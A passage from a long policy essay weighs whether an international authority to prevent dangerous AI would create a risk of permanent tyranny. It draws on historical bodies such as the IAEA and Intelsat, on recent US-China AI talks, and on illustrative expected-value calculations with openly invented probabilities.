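Some of the window may already have closed. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a more dangerous one. Amodei wrote in September that AI was already speeding up the creation of its successors. If that help is substantial, governments may need to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. The MIRI draft allowed people to keep using existing models partly because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence, an assumption that now looks out of date.

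### Would waiting lead to a more intrusive authority?

Barnett has a strong case that it would. The changes he considers hardest to undo all increase the number of machines an enforcer would have to watch.

But monitoring technology could improve too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a covert attack by a capable state. Such controls might let inspectors check chips without moving them or entering the building. Older chips would lack these controls, however, and would still need tracing.

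An early authority also has more time to entrench itself, and it might prove unnecessary. Caplan would add that people have often overreacted to frightening predictions. Acting early doesn't guarantee that the authority would stay unobtrusive either. If secret research continued despite the ban, officials would have to keep lowering the limits and would still end up restricting ordinary computers, only more slowly.

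On balance, waiting probably increases the intrusion needed for a given level of safety. This is a better argument for preparing to impose limits than for imposing all of them now, since most of the preparations would be fairly easy to abandon. But they carry risks. If small firms and poor countries can only rent computing power, inspectors have fewer places to visit, but the owners of the largest data centres can cut everyone else off. The bottlenecks that make a narrow authority possible would also help someone who wanted to seize power.

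### What earlier international bodies could do

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the United Nations with a plan for an authority far stronger than the one in the MIRI draft. The authority would have owned or managed every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. The American advisers who devised the original plan thought that inspection alone would fail, because the same material could fuel a power station or a bomb. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and said that no country should be able to veto it.

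The plan failed because the United States would scrap its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Soviet opposition kept it from taking effect. The authority never existed, so nobody knows whether it would have abused its powers. The same dispute over who gives up power first could easily arise over AI, since Amodei's three steps include an agreement with China while America keeps its lead.

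The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, received much less power. It inspects nuclear sites, reports what it finds and can refer offenders to the UN Security Council, but it has no forces of its own. According to the MIRI draft, it monitors more than 700 declared facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Its powers grew after the Gulf War of 1991 revealed a large secret programme in Iraq. The agency then drew up a protocol that let inspectors look for undeclared activity. Each country had to accept the protocol separately, and more than 140 had done so by 2025.

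The IAEA, a global inspectorate, has lasted for nearly seventy years without becoming a tyranny, which is encouraging evidence that narrow agencies need not grow into general ones. But it could never have coerced a great power, and it was too weak to stop North Korea from withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues want stronger enforcement for AI, where a single failure could be fatal. An agency with that much force would lack some of the weakness that has made the IAEA safe.

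MacAskill has suggested Intelsat as another model. The United States and mostly Western partner countries founded it in 1964 to build a shared system of communications satellites. Members invested and received votes roughly in proportion to their use of the system. An American company, Comsat, began with 61% of the shares, but under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on Intelsat's board. Membership eventually passed 140 countries. Intelsat's control of the market weakened as members allowed competing satellites, and in 2001 it became a private company.

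Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes accept a smaller share of control in return for partners, money and a larger market. It would be a useful model for sharing the benefits of AI and making joint decisions about development. But it is a poor model for a ban, because the world could tolerate rival satellites, while an Intelsat for superintelligence would have to either suppress its competitors or race against them. If it built superintelligence, anyone who seized control of it would also gain far more power than a telephone network could give them.

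### The talks between the United States and China

Any narrow authority over AI would need both the United States and China. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a regular dialogue on the technology and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American announcement called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version called it the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

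In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public information about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

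Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. By the end of the month, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

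Scher and colleagues imagine countries reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with joint declarations and secure communications. The two governments have started on these but have not taken the next steps, which include telling each other where their data centres are and giving notice of large training runs. Nothing agreed so far limits what either country may build, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The talks are therefore unlikely to create an entrenched authority, but they also do little to restrain the race.

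They also leave out nearly everyone else. In the magazine *Noema*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a global citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery would hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. It could give people in small or undemocratic countries a voice that a deal between two presidents would deny them. Its members would be hard to bribe in advance because nobody would know who they were before the lottery.

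Governments can ignore an assembly. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member French climate assembly "without filter", but he and parliament later weakened or dropped many of them. A world authority that supplied an assembly's experts and AI advisers could also influence its conclusions. Landemore's idea would protect people better if the assembly had a specific legal power, such as the power to end the authority's mandate by refusing to renew it, and if national governments were prepared to enforce its decision.

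### Could an authority remove its own safeguards?

With an expiry date, the authority ends unless its supporters act to renew it. But renewal can become routine. Every year for more than four decades, American presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Members can also abolish the date, as the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995 when they extended it indefinitely. An authority with enough force could ignore the expiry date. Roman dictators traditionally served for six months at most, until Sulla and then Caesar, each with an army behind him, held the office without that limit. An expiry date works best if someone other than the authority decides whether to renew it and controls its money and chips. Even then, letting a ban lapse while the danger remained could restart the race.

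A right to leave is especially hard to combine with a ban on superintelligence. If a country can leave and build it, the ban fails, but if other countries will bomb its data centres when it tries, its freedom to leave is very limited. The right could still protect everything outside the ban, so a country that left might be unable to train advanced AI but keep its army, borders, trade and independent courts. The authority could take this right away only if it could defeat the country or cut off something it needed. Computing power could become one of those needs, so members should be able to run essential services without the authority's permission.

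A narrow mandate is easy to write but hard to keep narrow when technology changes. The MIRI draft lets the coalition revise its definition of dangerous activities, because fixed wording would soon become obsolete. The European Coal and Steel Community shows how far a limited body can grow. It became the European Union, which now makes laws on farming, privacy and much else, though its members agreed to the treaties that extended its powers. Physical limits are more reliable than written ones. Inspectors whose equipment measures only the traffic between chips cannot read a company's emails, even if their superiors order them to. They would have to install different equipment, which the company could notice and refuse.

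Divided control of enforcement is stronger, because the authority can't vote it away. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval, much like those in Buterin's plan, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Suppose an attack needs the consent of three bodies, and each has a 10% chance of capture by the same would-be ruler. If the captures are independent, the chance that all three occur is 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that the bodies' leaders make a deal to rule together, the total risk is about 5%. Dividing control protects much better against a single usurper than against collusion, so some of the power to refuse should belong to countries or institutions with little to gain from a deal between the strongest.

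Limits on using AI as staff would help protect all the other safeguards. An authority that needed thousands of human inspectors, engineers and soldiers would have to persuade them to ignore an expiry date or attack a member that wanted to leave, whereas loyal AI would do so without persuasion. But the authority could gradually get around this limit by giving AI more of the work while a few people kept approving the AI's decisions. The Shenzhen pledge would also allow this if "involved" meant only that someone had pressed a button.

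Outsiders could check whether enough people still had the knowledge, time and legal right to refuse, and whether operations stopped when people refused. They would need to start checking from the beginning, because once an authority could enforce its orders without human help, there might be nobody left who could make it hire people again.

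## How to compare the two dangers

A government deciding whether to support a stronger world authority must weigh a lower chance of catastrophe against a higher chance of permanent tyranny. One simple rule is to support the authority if the fall in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by how bad catastrophe would be, is greater than the rise in the chance of permanent tyranny, multiplied by how bad that tyranny would be. The rule is only an illustration, but it helps show which disagreements matter.

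Suppose, with invented numbers, that the authority would cut the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5% and raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 5% to 12%. Catastrophe becomes less likely by 10 percentage points and tyranny more likely by 7, so the authority is the better choice unless tyranny is more than 10/7, or about 1.4, times as bad as catastrophe.

But rivalry can also end in tyranny, because one side may win. If rivalry already carries a 10% chance of tyranny, the authority adds only 2 percentage points to that risk, and the threshold rises to 5. Someone who thinks tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe should reject the authority in the first case and accept it in the second.

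### What each view would change

Supporters of the four positions would put different numbers into the rule. These are also invented:

| View | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of tyranny | The proposal is better unless tyranny is worse than catastrophe by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 40% → 5% | 5% → 12% | 5 |
| An entrenched authority is the greater danger | 15% → 10% | 5% → 30% | 0.2 |
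| A coalition of democracies | 15% → 10% | 15% → 8% | No limit, since both dangers fall |
| Divided but restrained power | 15% → 9% | 5% → 6% | 6 |

In the first two rows the proposal is a world authority, and in the others it is the coalition or mutual restraint.

Supporters of a single authority would mainly raise the estimated chance of catastrophe under rivalry. Caplan and Hanson would change nearly every estimate in the comparison. Both expect an authority's powers to outlast the emergency, and Hanson would also include the authority's own fatal mistakes in the chance of catastrophe.

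Amodei fears that an autocracy will win if the democracies fall behind, so a democratic lead seems to reduce both dangers. Katzke and Futerman would dispute this. If competing for the lead raised the chance of catastrophe to 20%, a democratic coalition would be worth forming only if tyranny were more than about 0.7 times as bad as the catastrophe.

MacAskill gives some support to the low figure for tyranny under a coalition. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that several are unlikely to all do so. If five members each had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that at least three would is about 6%. But if one member owned most of the computing power, its own 20% chance would matter much more.

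### Is permanent tyranny as bad as extinction?

The usual definitions put extinction and permanent tyranny in the same category. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes, covers the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation locked into a terrible form, "with little or no value". If extinction and tyranny are both worth about nothing, they are equally bad, and one can add their probabilities. In the first example, the authority cuts the total from 20% to 17%, so having it is slightly better than not having it.

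But one existential catastrophe can be worse than another. If a flourishing future has a value of 100 and extinction a value of 0, a tyranny worth 30 is 0.7 times as bad as extinction, and one worth −100 is twice as bad. The threshold of 1.4 corresponds to a tyranny worth about −43, and the threshold of 5 to one worth −400. So if the catastrophe in the first example is extinction, anyone who thinks life under the tyranny would be better than extinction should choose the authority.

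Most people in North Korea presumably want to go on living, which suggests that even a harsh dictatorship can be better than extinction. But according to *Stable totalitarianism*, billions of people being trapped with little hope of recovery would be as bad as extinction or worse. A 2017 report by the Global Priorities Project, quoted in Annabaa (2020), warned that a long future under a particularly brutal world state "could arguably be worse than complete extinction".

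The worst cases could matter more than the typical one. Suppose 99 out of 100 permanent tyrannies would be dreary but bearable, with a value of 20, and one would torture people on a vast scale, with a value of −10,000. The average value is then about −80, which makes tyranny 1.8 times as bad as extinction and reverses the answer in the first example.

*Beyond Existential Risk* takes this much further, describing a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Ten times as many such beings would plausibly be ten times as bad, but making a wonderful society ten times larger does not seem to make it ten times better. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad, then even a tiny chance of the worst future outweighs everything else. There are roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach,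 so a chance of little more than one in 10<sup>22</sup> that somebody would fill them all with suffering could make human survival bad on average.

The paper treats this as a difficulty for theories that put an upper limit on value. It is also hard to see how anyone could act on it, because nobody can tell whether a treaty raises or lowers a probability that small. A chance of one in a hundred, however, is a good reason to care about what kind of person might capture an authority as well as how likely capture is.

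How much these dangers matter depends on one's moral theory. According to a reference article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a classical utilitarian might call a world a dystopia even if everyone lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because it would still be far worse than the best possible world. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that definitions based on lost value rest on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might think extinction is much worse than tyranny because it would kill all of them, while someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might think tyranny is much worse.

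The catastrophes also include many that humanity would survive. Suppose only a fifth of the catastrophes the authority prevented would have been unrecoverable. A person who cared only about the very long run might then count a fall of 2 points instead of 10, and the authority would be better only if tyranny were less than about 0.3 times as bad as extinction.

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that a disaster that killed billions could have permanent effects even if humanity recovered. The disaster might destroy today's democracies, and he suspects that the world is more democratic now than it would be if history ran again. He also expects survivors to be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas.

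### Which danger could people reverse?

Nobody can reverse human extinction, but people might be able to end a tyranny. The 5% and 12% in the first example should therefore be the chances of a *permanent* tyranny, not of any tyranny starting.

To put Caplan's argument in numbers, suppose instead that the 5% and 12% are the chances that a worldwide tyranny begins under rivalry and under a world authority. Suppose also that 40% of tyrannies that arise from rivalry would last indefinitely, compared with 80% of those that arise from a world authority, because rivalry might leave some outsiders able to resist. The chance of permanent tyranny is then 2% under rivalry and 9.6% under the authority. The rise is 7.6 points, and the threshold falls slightly, to 1.3.

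If only 10% of tyrannies would be permanent in either case, the rise is 0.7 points, and the authority is better unless tyranny is more than 14 times as bad. So the rule depends heavily on whether AI can make a regime permanent. The history of ordinary states supports a low figure, but those states all needed human staff. The rule also greatly understates how bad a tyranny that lasted 1,000 years but left the future open would be for the forty or so generations who lived under it.

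### Losses without a tyrant

A world authority could make the future worse without becoming a tyranny. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase its control over citizens, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all times. The government would therefore lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what it could be, but someone who tried only to minimise existential risk would still choose it.

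Small losses of this kind could easily determine which option is better in the first example too. If catastrophe and tyranny are both worth nothing, rivalry leaves an 80% chance of a good future and the authority leaves an 83% chance. The authority loses its advantage if good futures under it are more than about 3.6% less valuable. If rivalry carried a 10% chance of tyranny, that threshold would rise to about 9.6%.

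Bostrom suggested a reason to ignore such losses. He thought that many civilisations that start out good enough might gradually approach the best possible path. Nearly every future would then be either excellent or almost worthless, and only the chance of catastrophe would matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that people might never discover what is valuable, or might discover it and not care. Different groups might also control different parts of space and use them very differently, which would give the future as a whole a value somewhere in between. The reply is convincing, though nobody knows whether 5% is a realistic loss.

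Rivalry can also cause losses without a tyrant. An EA Forum article describes an "undesired dystopia", which nobody wants but nobody can escape alone. In an example by the writer Scott Alexander, one rule requires everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and a second requires everyone to unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but it survives because they can't coordinate. A permanent arms race could be a milder version of such a system.

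### Keeping options open

People know very little about these probabilities, and they may be wrong about what is valuable. That is a reason to prefer arrangements that later generations can change, even if those arrangements look slightly worse today. The benefit of being able to decide later is called option value. An authority that prevented extinction would also keep later choices open, so option value does not automatically favor rivalry.

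MacAskill recommends making new global institutions explicitly temporary. A law might expire after twenty years unless people renewed it, or after computers had done a certain amount of work. The second kind of limit would make sense if AI brought decades of change in a few years. He thinks temporary rules are especially sensible where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as on the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He based the number on how long it took for half the adults alive at any time to die.

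Intelsat is a more recent precedent. Its founders began with interim agreements and started negotiating the permanent ones five years later. MacAskill thinks other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because its first terms were temporary.

Temporary authority is most useful when the danger comes early. Suppose an authority could prevent 10 points of catastrophe risk this century, 8 of them in the first twenty years, but would add 7 points of tyranny risk spread evenly over the hundred years. In the first twenty years, it prevents 8 points of catastrophe risk and adds 1.4 points of tyranny risk, so it is better to have it unless tyranny is more than 5.7 times as bad as catastrophe. In the other eighty years, it prevents 2 points and adds 5.6, so it is better only if tyranny is less than about 0.36 times as bad. Many people would put tyranny somewhere between those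 two thresholds, and so would want the authority for the first twenty years only.

An expiry date works only if the authority leaves when its time is up. If there were a 20% chance that it would refuse, the threshold for creating it would fall from 5.7 to about 3.3. Even the lower figure rests on the generous assumption that an authority that refused to leave would be no more dangerous than one people had chosen to keep. An expiry date is therefore much more useful if outsiders can enforce it.

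### The long reflection

MacAskill's long reflection is the most ambitious plan for keeping options open. In 2018 he imagined perhaps ten billion people, by then almost safe from extinction, spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before they settled the stars. He pointed out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. People today are probably making mistakes just as bad. Humanity might last for billions of years, so 10,000 years would be a short time to spend avoiding those mistakes.

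Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that humanity would have to make many of the most important decisions before the long reflection could begin. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, for example, the world might need a global government, but whether to have one is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to settle. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the same criticism and adds that achieving safety and keeping options open may conflict at every stage, so humanity can't simply achieve safety before turning to the task of keeping its options open.

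Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would wait. The first to leave for the stars might gain a great deal, and the more people expected somebody to leave, the less reason they would have to hold back. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could keep everyone waiting. Hanson made a similar objection. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he also doubts that expert deliberation has changed people's values much so far.

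So keeping options open may itself require lasting enforcement, and the total risk from the enforcer grows with time. If the enforcer had a 0.05% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total risk would be about 0.5% over ten years, 39% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 10,000 years.

A shorter or lighter version of the long reflection would be much safer. Hanson quotes a proposal for the "bare minimum" of international rules needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone else. Such rules would prevent some disasters without holding back all of civilisation, though they might not stop a race into space. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan, and AI could do an enormous amount of the thinking quickly.

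In Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), Torges examined how short such a reflection could be. He thinks AI could greatly speed up learning facts, but not what he calls "becoming", a change in what a person values. An AI might correctly predict that, after years of thought, a man would give up his desire for revenge. Hearing this would not remove the desire, because he would not have gone through those years. Torges thinks a reflection could be finished in months only if people handed almost all of it to AI, and that their future selves might want a world they would find alien today. Handing over the decision might also be very hard to undo.

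MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests starting with short, temporary steps toward "viatopia", his word for a society on track for a nearly best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. The leaders of the leading country could pause AI development for one month, then extend the pause if they still needed time. After human-level AI arrived, representatives of every country could spend a month writing a constitution, and might agree on one that lasted only a year. With short steps like these, nobody has to decide now how much time people will need.

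A commenter replied that agreeing to longer and longer terms is a gradual kind of lock-in. The objection is fair, because MacAskill's own "lock-in escape velocity" works the same way. But representatives at a convention could change their minds, whereas a ruler who entrenches himself wants the same thing at every step. That difference would disappear if the same people kept renewing their own mandate.

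### How many people should hold power?

Another way to protect the future is for people with different values to share control of it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of power-holders is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do today.

One reason is that people with very good values and a strong commitment to acting on them may be rare. In a simple model, one person in 10,000 wants to fill the universe with flourishing lives. Another person in 10,000 wants to use distant resources for something incompatible with that, and everyone else cares little about what happens far away. The two committed groups buy the distant resources and divide them, and the future's value equals the first group's share.

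With 25 power-holders, the future has on average only 0.25% of its possible value, because both groups are probably empty. With 1,000, the average is about 9%, and with 10,000 it is about 43%. Beyond that, it levels off at 50%.

A wider spread of power could also make it easier to pay for things that everyone values a little. If each person values a shared good a thousandth as much as their own favourite project, at least 1,000 people have to contribute before a deal to fund it benefits them all. And people with equal power can challenge one another's values.

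But the more people hold power, the greater the chance that at least one of them would destroy everything. If one person in a million would do so, the chance of having at least one such person is 1% among 10,000 power-holders and 63% among a million. This matters only if one person alone could do that much damage, which is rather unlikely according to the essay.

There is also an argument for having a single decision-maker. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill considers a case in which the future is good only if people get several separate things right. Suppose there are five, and a different person decides each one with a 60% chance of success. The chance that all five go well is about 8%. A single person who is equally likely to get everything right or everything wrong would have a 50% chance. MacAskill does not recommend looking for such a person. He warns that people who gather power for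 a good cause may not use it as they intended, and he thinks a single superintelligence project would increase the risk of autocracy.

The models depend heavily on guesses, and their author thinks the best number of power-holders is probably higher than the models' results. They also assume that the power-holders can make and keep bargains with one another. A small group that seized power would probably come from the same company or government and think alike, so the views of 25 conspirators might be little more varied than those of one.

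None of this shows that rivalry is better than a world authority, because the number of states is a poor measure of how widely people share power. A democratic world parliament could represent billions of people with different values, while three rival dictatorships might represent only their three rulers. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* makes a related point against MacAskill, arguing that societies can preserve a variety of values without permanent war and that he pays too little attention to the institutions that would prevent empire.

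### Where the rule misleads

The probabilities are guesses, and small changes in them can change the answer a lot. If the chance of tyranny could rise by anywhere from 1 to 15 percentage points, the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to about 0.7. Existing estimates don't narrow this range much, because neither Caplan's 5% nor Torges's 23% shows how much a particular authority would change the risk. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people who study the long-term future make too little use of economics, law and political science, and that these fields tend to make bad futures look less likely.

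The two dangers are also linked. A war or plague could lead frightened survivors to accept a dictator. Suppose a tenth of catastrophes would end in permanent tyranny, and the original figures for tyranny left this out. The authority would then prevent 1 point of tyranny by preventing 10 points of catastrophe, and the threshold would rise from 1.4 to 1.7. But an incompetent tyranny might also cause a catastrophe.

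The most serious mistake would be to treat the choice as all or nothing. Suppose an agency with power only over the largest data centres would cut the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 9% and raise the chance of tyranny from 5% to 6%. Going on to create a general world authority would cut the chance of catastrophe further, to 5%, but raise the chance of tyranny to 12%. The first step is worth taking unless tyranny is more than six times as bad as catastrophe. The second lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of tyranny by 6, so it is worth taking only if tyranny is less than about two-thirds as bad. Someone who thought the two equally bad should therefore want the agency and oppose the general authority, even though the general authority would still look better than no authority.

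Caplan might reply that the first step makes the second more likely. If there were a 30% chance that the agency would grow into a general authority, the threshold for creating it would fall from 6 to about 2.6.
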